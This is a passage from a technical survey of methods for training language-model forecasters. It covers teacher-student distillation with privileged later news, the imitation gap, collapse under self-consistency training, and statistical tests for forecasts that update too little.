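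The gains may also disappear with more data or longer training. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, repeated the first simulation with more data. The student's accuracy was 92% alone and 95% with the teacher on 500 examples, 94% and 95% on 1,000, and the same either way on 2,000. In other published experiments, they could close the gap by training the ordinary model for longer or by replacing the privileged information with a constant. On four real datasets, from fields including online shopping, healthcare and aviation, the leading methods did no better than a model without privileged information. The researchers also note that the proof of the faster rate covers only certain support vector machines, and that the assumption about learning from probabilities is hard to satisfy in general.

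This is a serious objection to the general theory, but bootstrapping may still help. The simulations showed a benefit when there were few similar questions, which is often the case in forecasting. Later forecasts can also supply targets for questions that have not resolved. The comparisons above did not test this use, because every training example had a known label.

### The imitation gap

A student can do worse by copying a well-informed expert than by acting on what it knows. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game about opening doors. In a four-door version, one door always gives a reward of 1 but needs a fixed code, which the player can discover by trial and error. The other three open freely. One of them gives a reward of 2, the other two each give a loss of 2, and the winning door is chosen at random each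 round.

The expert knows which door gives a reward of 2 and always opens it. The student sees only that the expert opens one of the three free doors, so it learns to pick among them at random. Its average reward is (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or −2/3. If it had ignored the expert and learned the code, its reward would have been 1 every time.

Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher's behaviour and the student's the imitation gap. They prove that a student trained with cross-entropy ends up with the teacher's average behaviour over all the situations that look the same to the student:

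π_S(*a* | *x*) = E[ π_T(*a* | *s*) | *x* ]

Here *s* is the full situation, *x* is the part of it the student sees, and π_S and π_T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher choose action *a*.

Averaging works very badly for choosing doors but does no harm when the student is forecasting a probability. If *a* is the answer "yes", the student learns the average of the teacher's probabilities over bills that look alike in September. That average is the right forecast if the teacher is calibrated.

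A forecaster that searches for evidence also takes actions, and the imitation gap can make those actions worse. Suppose any of three committees could block the bill, and the teacher can see from later news which one did. The teacher would search that committee's records and ignore the others. A student that copied it would pick a committee at random, when a status report covering all three would have been more useful. A developer can avoid this by rewarding searches based on the accuracy of the student's own forecasts.

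### Why reasons do not average out

The teacher's reasoning is riskier to copy than its number. Suppose that on 1 September the committee has not voted and several of its members are undecided. The teacher has also read September's news, and it writes this invented rationale:

> The committee approved the bill on 20 September, so the main obstacle is gone. Opposition was never firm, and the sponsors should find the remaining votes. My forecast is 45%.

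A filter for later facts would catch the first line. It would miss the second, which mentions no later event, even though the teacher's certainty that opposition was weak comes only from having the result of the vote. A student trained on that line would learn to be just as certain without having the result.

After an unfavourable vote, the same teacher might write that support was never as strong as it looked, and forecast 15%. A student trained on both kinds of rationale would produce one or the other at random, then give the forecast that matches it. As with token matching, its forecasts would be right only on average. Each answer would also include a confident explanation that the student had no evidence for.

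Some evidence suggests this loss of doubt occurs. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) cite studies in which teachers with richer context expressed less uncertainty and discouraged words that signal reconsideration. Doubting less may save a student time in mathematics, but a forecaster needs phrases like "unless the committee delays" to describe how the forecast could fail.

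References to hidden material are easier to spot. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, the teacher and student differed unusually widely on a few words that referred to the extra information, such as "hint". Penalising the use of these words made little difference to final performance.

### Do students learn from the extra information at all?

Qiu and Agarwal tested a self-teacher for mathematics stage by stage, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The teacher's extra information was a worked solution. On problems the model had failed in all 12 earlier attempts, the solution raised the teacher's success rate from at most 3% to between 41% and 64%. When the teacher took over an attempt that already contained an error, it reached a valid solution 74.5% to 88.5% of the time with the worked solution, compared with 48.5% to 66% without it.

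Yet when asked whether an unfinished attempt was correct so far, the teacher flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error. In most settings, the divergence between teacher and student, which the student is trained to reduce, was no larger on wrong attempts than on correct ones. The teacher could evidently use the worked solution to finish a problem without identifying where the student had gone wrong.

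The students' gains did not depend on the teacher seeing the solution either. The largest lasting gains came when the teacher ran in a mode meant for long reasoning and the student did not. After 100 updates, students whose teacher saw only the problem outscored those whose teacher also saw the solution by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 percentage points for the three model sizes, although the first difference is within the margin of error. Qiu and Agarwal conclude that the students had mostly learned from the teacher's reasoning mode. This supports the suspicion that the students in the experiments by Tian and colleagues did too.

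Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, replaced the solution with a worked example from a different mathematics problem and told the teacher not to treat it as a hint. Across three model sizes and three competitions, this gave the highest average accuracy in eight of nine comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on one competition, accuracy was 28.5% before training, 45.0% with the correct solution in the teacher's prompt and 55.8% with the worked example. Worked examples from physics lowered accuracy and often led the model to repeat itself endlessly.

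In another test, the teacher was given the final answer without any working. With the 4-billion-parameter model and teacher and student in the same mode, accuracy fell below its starting level on all three competitions. It fell much further when the teacher was given only the problem, so the answer helped somewhat. For the bill, the equivalent would be a teacher that is told the bill passed but given nothing about why.

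A financial experiment in *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (Yu and Gorlla, 2026) suggests the same thing. Yu and Gorlla trained GPT-OSS-20B with a method they call Fin-SD. When the model gets a problem wrong, a copy of it is given the correct answer, finds the first faulty step and writes a short critique. The method cuts the attempt off just before that step, shows the critique only to the teacher, and trains the student on its next 100 tokens. Accuracy on 238 hard problems rose from 69.16% to 72.19%, a gain of 3.03 points. When Yu and Gorlla replaced every critique with the sentence "Your mistake is conceptual", the gain was 3.36 points.

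The results for the two hints differ by far less than results vary between runs, and even the gain over the untrained model is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. The generic hint also kept some hindsight, because the model had used the correct answer to decide where to cut the attempt. Yu and Gorlla suggest that the location of the correction mattered more than its content. They contrast this with a study of tool-using agents in which better-written feedback did help, possibly because it supplied facts the agent lacked, whereas the financial critiques mostly reminded the model of conventions it already knew.

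None of these experiments tests forecasting under uncertainty. Their problems have fixed answers, and Yu and Gorlla excluded tasks with more than one justifiable assumption. A forecast of 0.30 for a bill that later passes may contain no mistake, unlike a wrong answer in mathematics, which contains one that someone can find. A teacher looking for the first faulty step in a forecast could therefore blame sound reasoning. Later news also changes the right probability, whereas a worked solution leaves the right answer unchanged, so later news may matter more to a forecasting teacher than solutions did to the teachers in these experiments.

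The controls are still useful. Following Ichihara and colleagues, a developer could train a second student with a teacher that reads later news about an unrelated bill. That news should leave the teacher's probability near 0.30. If the second student improves as much as the first, the bill's own later news did not cause the first student's improvement.

### Withholding targets

One remedy is to withhold the teacher's targets that the student is least likely to be able to match. *Learning from the Future*, the recommender study in which the teacher also sees a user's later choices, measures the KL divergence between teacher and student for each example in a training batch and withholds the targets for the examples with the largest divergence. It also averages the teacher's weights over time to steady the targets. The method beat ordinary training of the same models by 19.8% on average, and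 the best competing method in each setting by 9.9%. In one analysis, the student kept about half of the teacher's gain, which suggests the rest depended on choices the user had yet to make.

The withholding itself had a less consistent effect. On video-game purchases, withholding the top fifth of targets improved the hit rate by about 7% over using all of them. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the user's actual choice was among the model's top 20 suggestions. On Yelp reviews, withholding made little difference.

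For probabilities, the same rule would cause a large bias. Forecasts for one fifth of the September bills rise to 0.80, and these diverge most from the student's 0.30. Dropping them leaves only targets of 0.175, so training would lower a correct forecast from 0.30 to 0.175. As the forecast fell, its gap from the dropped targets would widen, and the rule would keep excluding them. The recommender study would be unlikely to detect such an error, because it measured how high the right item ranked, not whether the probabilities were accurate.

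Weihs and colleagues use a safer method, which trains an auxiliary model to predict the teacher's action from the student's view. The student imitates the teacher where the prediction succeeds and learns from the task's reward elsewhere. The method outperformed pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and simple combinations of the two on navigation and coordination tasks.

A forecaster could similarly replace the most divergent targets with outcomes instead of dropping them. If the teacher is calibrated, four in five of the bills it puts at 0.80 will pass, so their outcomes also average 0.80 and the overall average stays at 0.30. However, outcomes are noisier targets, and they are available only for questions that have resolved.

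A third approach adjusts the target instead of choosing between targets. Qiu and Agarwal tested a published method, Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to what the original model would predict from the problem. After 100 updates with both models in long-reasoning mode, students trained this way scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained model, while those trained with ordinary self-distillation scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below it. So a worked solution can help a student if the developer constructs the target carefully. For a forecast, the adjustment should apply only to the reasoning, because keeping the predicted number close to the original model's would preserve any bias that model had.

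### Turning hindsight into short comments

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, worked with agents that complete customer-service and shopping tasks over many steps. They first gave the teacher a full successful attempt at the same task, and training then lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on retail service tasks from 27.2% to 22.5%. They attribute the drop to the teacher rewarding actions that matched the demonstration, whether or not those actions made sense at that point in the student's own attempt.

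HINT has the model read its finished attempt and write a brief diagnosis of each step. The teacher receives the diagnosis for the step it is scoring, the immediate result of that step and whether the attempt succeeded, but none of the later actions. HINT raised the success rate to 34.9%, compared with 33.2% for GRPO, which needed eight times as many attempts and about twice the computing time. On the shopping tasks, the success rate was 21.8% for the untrained model, 65.0% for GRPO and 68.8% for HINT.

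One of the researchers labelled 75 of the comments and judged about a third to be wrong or empty, including some that relied on information available only later. A student trained to imitate the suggested corrections directly scored only 29.1% on the retail tasks. Liu and colleagues argue that a bad comment does less harm when it only informs the teacher, because the student never has to reproduce it.

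A forecasting version could comment on each step of the September reasoning, such as "this gives too little weight to the undecided members". But a model that knows the outcome will tend to find the forecast too cautious if the bill passed and too confident if it failed. Basing each comment on a group of similar bills would reduce this problem. If seven of ten bills with undecided committees failed, the model has some basis for saying how much weight to give undecided members.

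### Training teacher and student together

A teacher may also need training to use its extra information. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* trains the teacher and student in one set of weights. The teacher sees the actions a larger model took on the same task, or a summary of them, and then attempts the task. Training rewards it for success and penalizes it for behaving too differently from the student. The student learns from the teacher's attempts, and a setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the training goes to each role.

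An 8-billion-parameter model trained with equal weight on the teacher and student roles had a success rate of 41.1% on travel planning and 30.6% on retail service, compared with 27.5% and 23.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Across 16 combinations of model, task and type of information, equal weighting was best in six or seven (the paper gives both figures) and worst in one. Training the student alone failed when the untrained teacher could not use the extra information. Training the teacher alone sometimes taught it to ignore that information.

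Performance generally fell as the initial difference between teacher and student grew, which favours showing a forecasting teacher one month of later news before showing it two. The pattern was weaker when the student wrote the training text itself. In that variant, richer information usually improved results, although a very large difference could still harm them.

Joint training helps with forecasts because it can use real outcomes to reward the teacher, which corrects mistakes in how the teacher reads the later news. But if the penalty pulls the teacher's forecasts back toward the student's, each round of training removes less of the student's error, as also happens when the checkpoint underreacts to news. Penalising differences in the reasoning but not in the final number would avoid weakening the correction and still keep the teacher's text close to what the student could write.

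## Preventing collapse to uninformative forecasts

If training doesn't use the questions' actual outcomes, a model's earlier and later forecasts can agree perfectly and still be useless. For example, if a model answers 0.30 to every question on every date, training its earlier forecasts toward its later ones changes nothing, because each forecast already equals its target.

### What agreement leaves open

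Any other constant would satisfy the training objective just as well, and so would many forecasts that move. If a set of forecasts meets the martingale condition, subtracting each one from 1 gives another set that does. The bill's forecasts would then be 0.70, 0.55 and 0.20, which would be believable for a bill in trouble, although this bill passed. A developer could also invent a probability for every possible state of the news on 1 November, set each October forecast to the average of the November probabilities that could follow it, and calculate the September forecasts from October's in the same way. No test of the revisions would show that the probabilities were invented. A model can learn from dated news how evidence tends to develop, but it can learn how often bills with that evidence pass only from outcomes.

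Training the last forecast on the outcome removes all these false solutions if the evidence has finitely many possible states and the model stores a separate forecast for each. Write *v*(*s*) for the forecast in state *s*. Training settles when two conditions hold:

- on the last date, *v*(*s*) equals the share of questions in state *s* that resolve yes;
- on every earlier date, *v*(*s*) equals the average of *v* over the states that follow *s*.

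Suppose *v* and *w* both meet these conditions, and let *d* = *v* − *w*. On the last date, *d* is zero because both forecasts equal the same share. On the date before, *d* is an average of zeros, so it is also zero. Repeating this step shows that *d* is zero on every date back to the first, so there is only one solution. The true probabilities meet both conditions, so they are that solution.

The argument also covers questions without a fixed deadline. Let *D* be the largest difference between *v* and *w* in any state. Applying the averaging condition *n* times shows that the difference in any state is at most *D* times the largest chance, from any state, that a question is still open after *n* steps. If every question eventually resolves, that chance goes to zero as *n* grows, so *v* and *w* must be equal.

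### Why the anchor slips in practice

The proof requires outcomes from every state on the last date, but a real question set may have them for only some states. In the earlier committee-vote example, half of the bills get a good vote, and by November equal numbers of these have a chance of 0.80 or 0.10. The other half get a bad vote and have a chance of 0.15. Suppose the model's November forecasts for these three groups are 0.90, 0.30 and 0.35 before training on outcomes. The table shows where the forecasts settle if the developer has plentiful, representative outcomes for only some groups.

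| Groups with outcomes | November forecasts | October, after a good or bad vote | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.60, 0.35 | 0.475 |
| Only bills at 0.80 | 0.80, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.55, 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Only bills at 0.15 | 0.90, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.15 | 0.375 |
| All three | 0.80, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.30 |

The forecasts in every row are consistent from September to November. The September error is the average of the November errors, weighted by the share of bills in each group. Outcomes for the bills close to passing reduce the September error only from 0.175 to 0.15, while outcomes for the larger group of stalled bills reduce it to 0.075. Each group also needs enough outcomes. With 25 outcomes, the estimate for the bills at 0.80 has a standard error of 0.08, and halving that takes 100 outcomes.

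Small errors add up over a long chain of forecasts. If each of ten forecasts is 0.01 higher than the average of the next forecast, or of the outcome in the case of the last one, the first forecast is 0.10 too high. A developer would have trouble detecting any one of those 0.01 gaps.

Shared weights are a more serious problem because they can erase information the model already had. Suppose a simple model forecasts 0.30 + *k* × tone, where tone is 1 after good news about a bill and −1 after bad news. In November the right value of *k* is 0.20, and the model starts there. A tone of 1 in one month is followed by an average tone of 0.5 in the next. After good news, then, the model forecasts 0.50, its next forecast averages 0.40, and training lowers *k* to 0.10. The later forecasts use the same *k*, so they also move toward 0.30, and the next round of training lowers *k* to 0.05. Without outcomes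 to train on, *k* approaches zero and the model's forecast for every bill approaches 0.30. Freezing the targets does not prevent this, because *k* still halves each time they are refreshed.

Training on outcomes stops the decline in *k*, but *k* settles lower when fewer questions have outcomes. With three dates and an outcome for every question, *k* settles at 0.10, a compromise between the dates. If only one question in ten has an outcome and every term in the loss counts equally, *k* settles at 0.018. A model with a separate *k* for each date would learn the right November value in both cases.

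### Consistency and accuracy in forecasters

Researchers have also tested consistency across related questions that a model answers on the same date. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) introduced ten checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. One of its two measures of inconsistency is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Across the models tested, overall inconsistency had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.85 with the Brier score, depending on the measure and the question set. Part of this correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

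One check, which closely resembles the martingale condition, compares the forecast for an event with the average of two conditional forecasts, one assuming that a related event happens and one assuming that it doesn't. Its correlation with the Brier score ranged from −0.11 to 0.77, so it was an unreliable guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that answers 50% to everything passes this check and the checks for negation and rephrasing.

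They also tried to enforce consistency by adjusting the forecasts of GPT-4o mini, without changing its weights. Four rounds of adjustment for negation cut the average violation of the negation check from 0.036 to 0.004. But the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201, and the average violation over all ten checks rose from 0.030 to 0.046. Adjusting for rephrasing improved the Brier score to 0.175, and adjusting for the conditional check improved it to 0.173. They found no reliable gain in accuracy overall.

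Consistency training works better when the loss includes outcomes. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026) trained a model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts for clusters of about seven related questions. The loss gave roughly equal weight to the Brier score, contradictions within the cluster and distance from the original forecasts. It used the outcome of only one question in each cluster. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, and there was an 86% reduction in violations of the rule that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

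When Yuan and colleagues dropped the consistency term and doubled the weight on outcomes, the Brier score improved by 9.7%, which was not significantly different from the result with the term, but consistency violations fell by only 52%. The consistency term therefore made the forecasts more coherent without making them measurably more accurate. Much of the improvement in accuracy came from the reasoning that GPT-5.1 wrote for each forecast. Without that text, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

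The experiment closest to bootstrapping is in *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Models answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their previous answers in context. Their probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. A self-consistency loss trained the earlier probabilities toward the later ones, using cross-entropy with a stop-gradient on the later ones.

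Training greatly reduced the drift. On three question sets, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of its accuracy when asked directly. Its calibration error fell on all three, such as from 0.107 to 0.067 on commonsense questions. Some of that gain came from the prompt, which included five answers sampled from the model beforehand. On one set, the untrained model with the same kind of prompt had a calibration error of 0.128, lower than the trained model's 0.157.

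Accuracy held up even though the loss used no correct answers, so training on agreement does not always ruin a model that starts out well informed. But Kim and colleagues warn that the method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct. Their models also received no new evidence between answers, whereas a forecaster reads a month of news between September and October.

### When models train on their own agreement

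Collapse is well documented in models trained on mathematics and science problems with majority votes in place of correct answers. The model answers each problem several times and earns a reward for every answer that matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

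*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards based on agreement and rewards based on the model's confidence. Performance rose and then fell with every reward, and the timing depended more on what the model knew at the start than on the training settings. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with majority voting improved on science questions, then collapsed toward a single output after 500 steps. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), performance peaked at about twice the original model's level before falling. A small set of problems with known answers was enough to find the peak and stop training there.

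Training on more problems can cause collapse. He et al. found training stable with 128 problems or fewer and consistently unstable with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to shared weights, which collect the training signal from all problems rather than from just one. While many problems are undecided, a slight shared preference for one answer can grow until it overrides the others. In simulations that collapsed, the agreement reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50. At one setting, collapse occurred above roughly 536 problems.

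Keeping the answers varied does not solve the problem. Ding trained a small network to judge which half of six digits had the larger sum, with a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced. The network no longer gave the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance. Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that, in a simplified model, a bonus that treats all answers alike can keep the correct answer among the samples but cannot overturn a wrong majority.

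*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It cites an experiment in which majority voting raised the accuracy of a mathematics model's most common answers from 66.4% to 85.2%. In the paper's own runs, wrong majority answers on held-out problems became correct about three times as often as they would from resampling alone. Training on the correct answers still gave better final results.

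A majority vote rewards certainty, so these results do not show when a forecaster would collapse. If the model answered yes or no about bills with a 0.30 chance of passing, most answers would be no, and training would push the probability to 0. Training toward a later forecast does not reward certainty in this way, so the forecaster is more likely to fail by giving nearly the same probability for every question. As in these results, though, the training signal can keep improving after accuracy has started to fall.

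The model's text may not reveal the problem either. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models trained by majority vote collapsed by putting a consistent wrong answer in the final answer box, while their scores on programming and general knowledge barely changed. A forecaster could similarly keep writing sensible analysis but end it with a meaningless number.

### A procedure for anchoring

No experiment has measured how many outcomes a chain of news forecasts needs. The calculations and results above suggest the following starting point.

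1. End half the training chains in an outcome. Then train copies with a third and a seventh, and use a smaller share only if the Brier score on held-out questions does not worsen. One in seven was enough for Yuan and colleagues, but their loss also kept forecasts close to the originals.

2. Count the outcomes by topic, by time left until the deadline and by the level of the last forecast. Fill gaps with older resolved questions. If a group has fewer than about 25 outcomes, merge it with a similar one or leave its open questions out of training.

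3. Average the outcome loss over resolved questions and the bootstrapping loss over all revisions, then give the two averages equal weight. If the developer adds up all the terms instead, each new open question weakens the outcomes. In the example with news tone, equal weighting keeps *k* at about 0.13 however many questions are open. For resolved questions, raising lambda gives the outcome more weight on earlier dates too.

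4. Give the last forecast of an open question no target. If the model's own stored forecast served as the target and one bill in five had resolved, each round would remove only a fifth of the error in the November forecasts.

5. Compute the targets with a frozen copy or a slowly moving teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. If the teacher takes 1% of the student's weights at each update, a sudden change in the student needs about 69 updates to get halfway into the teacher. This buys time to notice a problem but does not change which solutions are consistent.

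6. Before each refresh of a frozen copy, or at regular intervals with a moving teacher, score the new weights on resolved questions from outside the training set. If the Brier score has worsened, go back to the previous copy and raise the weight on outcomes.

### Warning signs

A collapsing model's forecasts bunch together, often near the base rate, which is the overall share of questions that resolve yes. Training on outcomes can also produce bunching. Levy's models settled at 50% when trained this way, and Xu and colleagues note that outcome rewards can encourage a model to forecast the base rate. A comparison run without bootstrapping, or training toward later forecasts, helps show whether bootstrapping is the cause. Some bunching is correct, because an overconfident model's forecasts should become less extreme.

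The Brier score can distinguish a justified retreat from a loss of information. Group *N* resolved questions by their forecasts. In group *k*, let *n*ₖ be the number of questions, *f*ₖ the forecast and *o*ₖ the share that resolved yes, and let *ō* be the share over all questions. Then

Brier score = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

The first sum is reliability, which measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The second is resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no, so higher is better. The last term is uncertainty, which depends only on the questions.

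If 30% of bills pass, uncertainty is 0.21. The calibrated November forecasts of 0.80 and 0.175 from the earlier example have a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0.0625, so their score is 0.21 − 0.0625 = 0.1475. A constant forecast of 0.30 also has a reliability of 0, but its resolution is 0, so its score is 0.21. A developer who tracked only calibration would rate the two models equally.

The invented figures below show how a collapse could look for November forecasts of bills that all stood near 0.30 in September.

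| Training round | Average squared revision since September | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.012 | 0.060 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.187 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.208 |

The first two rounds mostly correct overreaction, since calibration improves and resolution hardly changes. In later rounds, the forecasts keep moving closer together and calibration keeps improving, but the model becomes less able to tell bills apart. The developer should go back to the model from round 2.

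Resolution needs a reasonably large test set because chance differences between groups inflate it. With 100 questions in ten groups and a base rate of 30%, uninformative forecasts would have an average resolution of about 0.019. Recalculating resolution after shuffling the outcomes among the questions gives the right baseline. The developer should also calculate resolution separately for each topic and date, because good results on elections can hide a collapse on legislation.

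## Detecting and preventing forecasts that update too little

A model can still distinguish between bills but update its forecasts too little when news arrives. Its October forecast for a bill then stays close to its September forecast, which looks like the agreement that training is meant to produce. This usually happens because the training objective also moves the later forecast toward the earlier one.

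### How rewarding agreement shrinks revisions

Suppose again that the September forecast is 0.30 and that the evidence by November warrants 0.80 for one bill in five and 0.175 for the rest. Write *f* for the September forecast, *g* for the November forecast and *q* for the probability that the November evidence warrants. A developer who leaves out the stop-gradient and gives both terms equal weight trains on

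L = (*f* − *g*)² + (*g* − *o*)²

Averaged over outcomes, the second term is (*g* − *q*)² plus a constant. The loss is then smallest when *g* = (*f* + *q*)/2, so each November forecast moves only halfway to *q*. The two November forecasts become 0.55 and about 0.24. Their weighted average is still 0.30, so the September forecast doesn't change. November's expected Brier score worsens from 0.1475 to 0.163. September's remains 0.21, so a developer who scores only the September forecasts would miss the problem.

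With a stop-gradient, the first term directly changes only *f*. The November forecasts settle at 0.80 and 0.175, and the September forecast settles at their weighted average, 0.30. The September update can still affect the November forecasts through shared weights.

Forecasts update even less when few outcomes are known. If only one bill in five has resolved and the developer adds up all the terms, the November forecasts move only a sixth as far as they should, to 0.38 and 0.28. In a longer chain, the middle forecasts also move too little. With three dates and an outcome for every bill, the example bill's forecasts would settle at 0.30, 0.35 and 0.575 instead of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80.

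These figures are for squared error. Cross-entropy without a stop-gradient instead pushes forecasts toward certainty, as noted earlier.

In reinforcement learning, the same fault appears when a developer adds up one reward over all the dates and includes a penalty for disagreement between answers. The model then gets more reward if its November answer stays near its September one. The remedy is to reward each answer separately, comparing it with a later forecast or the outcome and never with an earlier forecast. Ye and colleagues rewarded each date separately in *AlphaBet*. Training on several dates per event gave a Brier score of 0.626, better than the 0.668 from training on one. The advantage was largest, at 0.072, for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed.

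If the later prompt includes the model's earlier answer, the model may also anchor on it. A stop-gradient does not prevent this, because the earlier answer influences the later forecast through the prompt text. Errors in the September forecast then shrink more slowly, as with the checkpoint that underreacted to news.

### Predicting the next revision

The simplest test for predictable revisions is the regression that He and colleagues used. With *p* as the forecast and Δ*p* as the revision that follows, its slope is the Martingale Score:

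M = Σ(Δ*p*ᵢ − mean Δ*p*)(*p*ᵢ − mean *p*) / Σ(*p*ᵢ − mean *p*)²

A slope above zero means that high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, so the model had updated too little. If the slope is negative, forecasts tend to return toward the average because the model had updated too much.

To detect stickiness, a developer needs the outcome, or at least one forecast made after the undersized revision. In the halfway example, the test would not detect the problem between September and November, because the undersized revisions of +0.25 and −0.0625 still average zero. But bills at 0.55 pass 80% of the time and bills at 0.2375 pass 17.5% of the time, so the final revisions average +0.25 and −0.0625, the same as the earlier ones, which gives a slope of 1.

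The second regression uses the previous revision as the predictor:

Δ*p*ₜ₊₁ = *a* + *b*Δ*p*ₜ + error

A positive *b* means revisions tend to continue in the same direction. In the sticky chain with three dates, the October forecast rises by only 0.05 after a good committee vote, and the November forecast then rises by another 0.05 on average, so *b* is 1. A negative *b* means the model overreacts and then corrects. The value of *b* also depends on how far apart the dates are, because a correction that takes two months may not show up in monthly revisions.

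### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin proposed a third test, which compares how far the forecasts move with how much uncertainty they remove. For a sequence from *p*₁ to *p*_T,

movement = Σ(*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)²

fall in uncertainty = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) − *p*_T(1 − *p*_T)

For a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2*p*ₜ − 1)(*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₊₁). Under the martingale condition, the second factor averages zero whatever the current forecast is, so movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average, however the news arrives.

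For the bill, the movement is 0.15² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.185, counting the last step to the outcome. The uncertainty falls from 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 to zero. The forecasts moved slightly less than the average for a bill that starts at 0.30, but a single bill is almost no evidence about the model. In the earlier committee-vote example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's movement would average exactly 0.21 over all bills, but it would be less than 0.21 on 85% of them and at least 0.745 on the other 15%.

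Augenblick and Rabin show that a single sequence can be suspicious if it moves a lot. Under rational updating, a sequence starting at 0.50 has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69. A single sequence with little movement is never enough to reject rational updating. Their rule of thumb is to run the test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, which takes about 15 resolved bills like this one. Detecting a 20% gap between movement and uncertainty at two standard errors would take nearly 150 bills.

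The table applies the tests to bills that stood at 0.30 in September, with November forecasts that are sticky, correct or too extreme.

| November forecasts | Slope of the final step on the November forecast | Average total movement (0.21 expected) | November Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.2375 | 1.00 | 0.179 | 0.163 |
| 0.80 and 0.175 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.1475 |
| 0.90 and 0.15 | −0.17 | 0.240 | 0.150 |

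In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the movement test detected common biases better than the regression on past revisions did. However, it can't detect predictable revisions from a forecast of 0.50. If every bill's forecast went from 0.50 to 0.75, the revisions would be completely predictable, yet movement and the fall in uncertainty would both be 0.0625.

Forecasts can also move too little for two reasons. A model that gives too little weight to news ends up less certain than it should be, while one that is biased toward its first forecast tends to end up overconfident. Checking the calibration of the last forecasts shows which problem the model has.

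For questions about a quantity, such as how many votes the bill will get, a single expected number per forecast is not enough to detect updating too little. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational forecaster, because the values provide no scale for judging the size of a revision. A developer can instead ask for the whole distribution. According to *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, the new forecast should on average put 10% of its probability below the old forecast's 10th percentile, and likewise for every other percentile.

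### Noise that hides stickiness

A language model's answers vary slightly from run to run, and this noise makes the model appear to overreact. If one answer is too high by chance, the next will probably be lower. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of this effect in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. If the noise has variance σ², a perfectly rational forecaster gets a Martingale Score of −σ²/(Var(*p*) + σ²) instead of zero, and its measured movement is too high by 2σ² per step.

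If repeated answers about a bill have a standard deviation of 0.05, this noise adds 0.01 to the movement over two steps. That would hide about a third of the shortfall in the sticky example.

Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using the forecast from one date earlier, whose noise is independent of the noise in the current revision:

corrected M = Cov(Δ*p*ₜ, *p*ₜ₋₁) / Cov(*p*ₜ, *p*ₜ₋₁)

On a simulated rational forecaster, this changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correction for movement estimates the noise from how often consecutive revisions reverse each other. It assumes that underlying revisions don't tend to be followed by others in the same direction, but a sticky model's revisions do. So a developer looking for stickiness should measure the noise directly by running each prompt several times.

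### Do language models update too little?

He et al. found positive slopes in 51 of 54 setups in which a model reasoned step by step. The setups combined six models from 2024 and 2025 with three system prompts and three kinds of question (event forecasts, contested opinions from a debating forum and decisions on academic papers). A separate model read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. At a slope of 0.037, the gap between a belief that starts at 0.80 and one that starts at 0.30 widens by about 0.02 per step, which can add up over a long chain of reasoning.

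Larger slopes were associated with worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. Telling the model to think critically reduced the slope on these questions, but not reliably on the others. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

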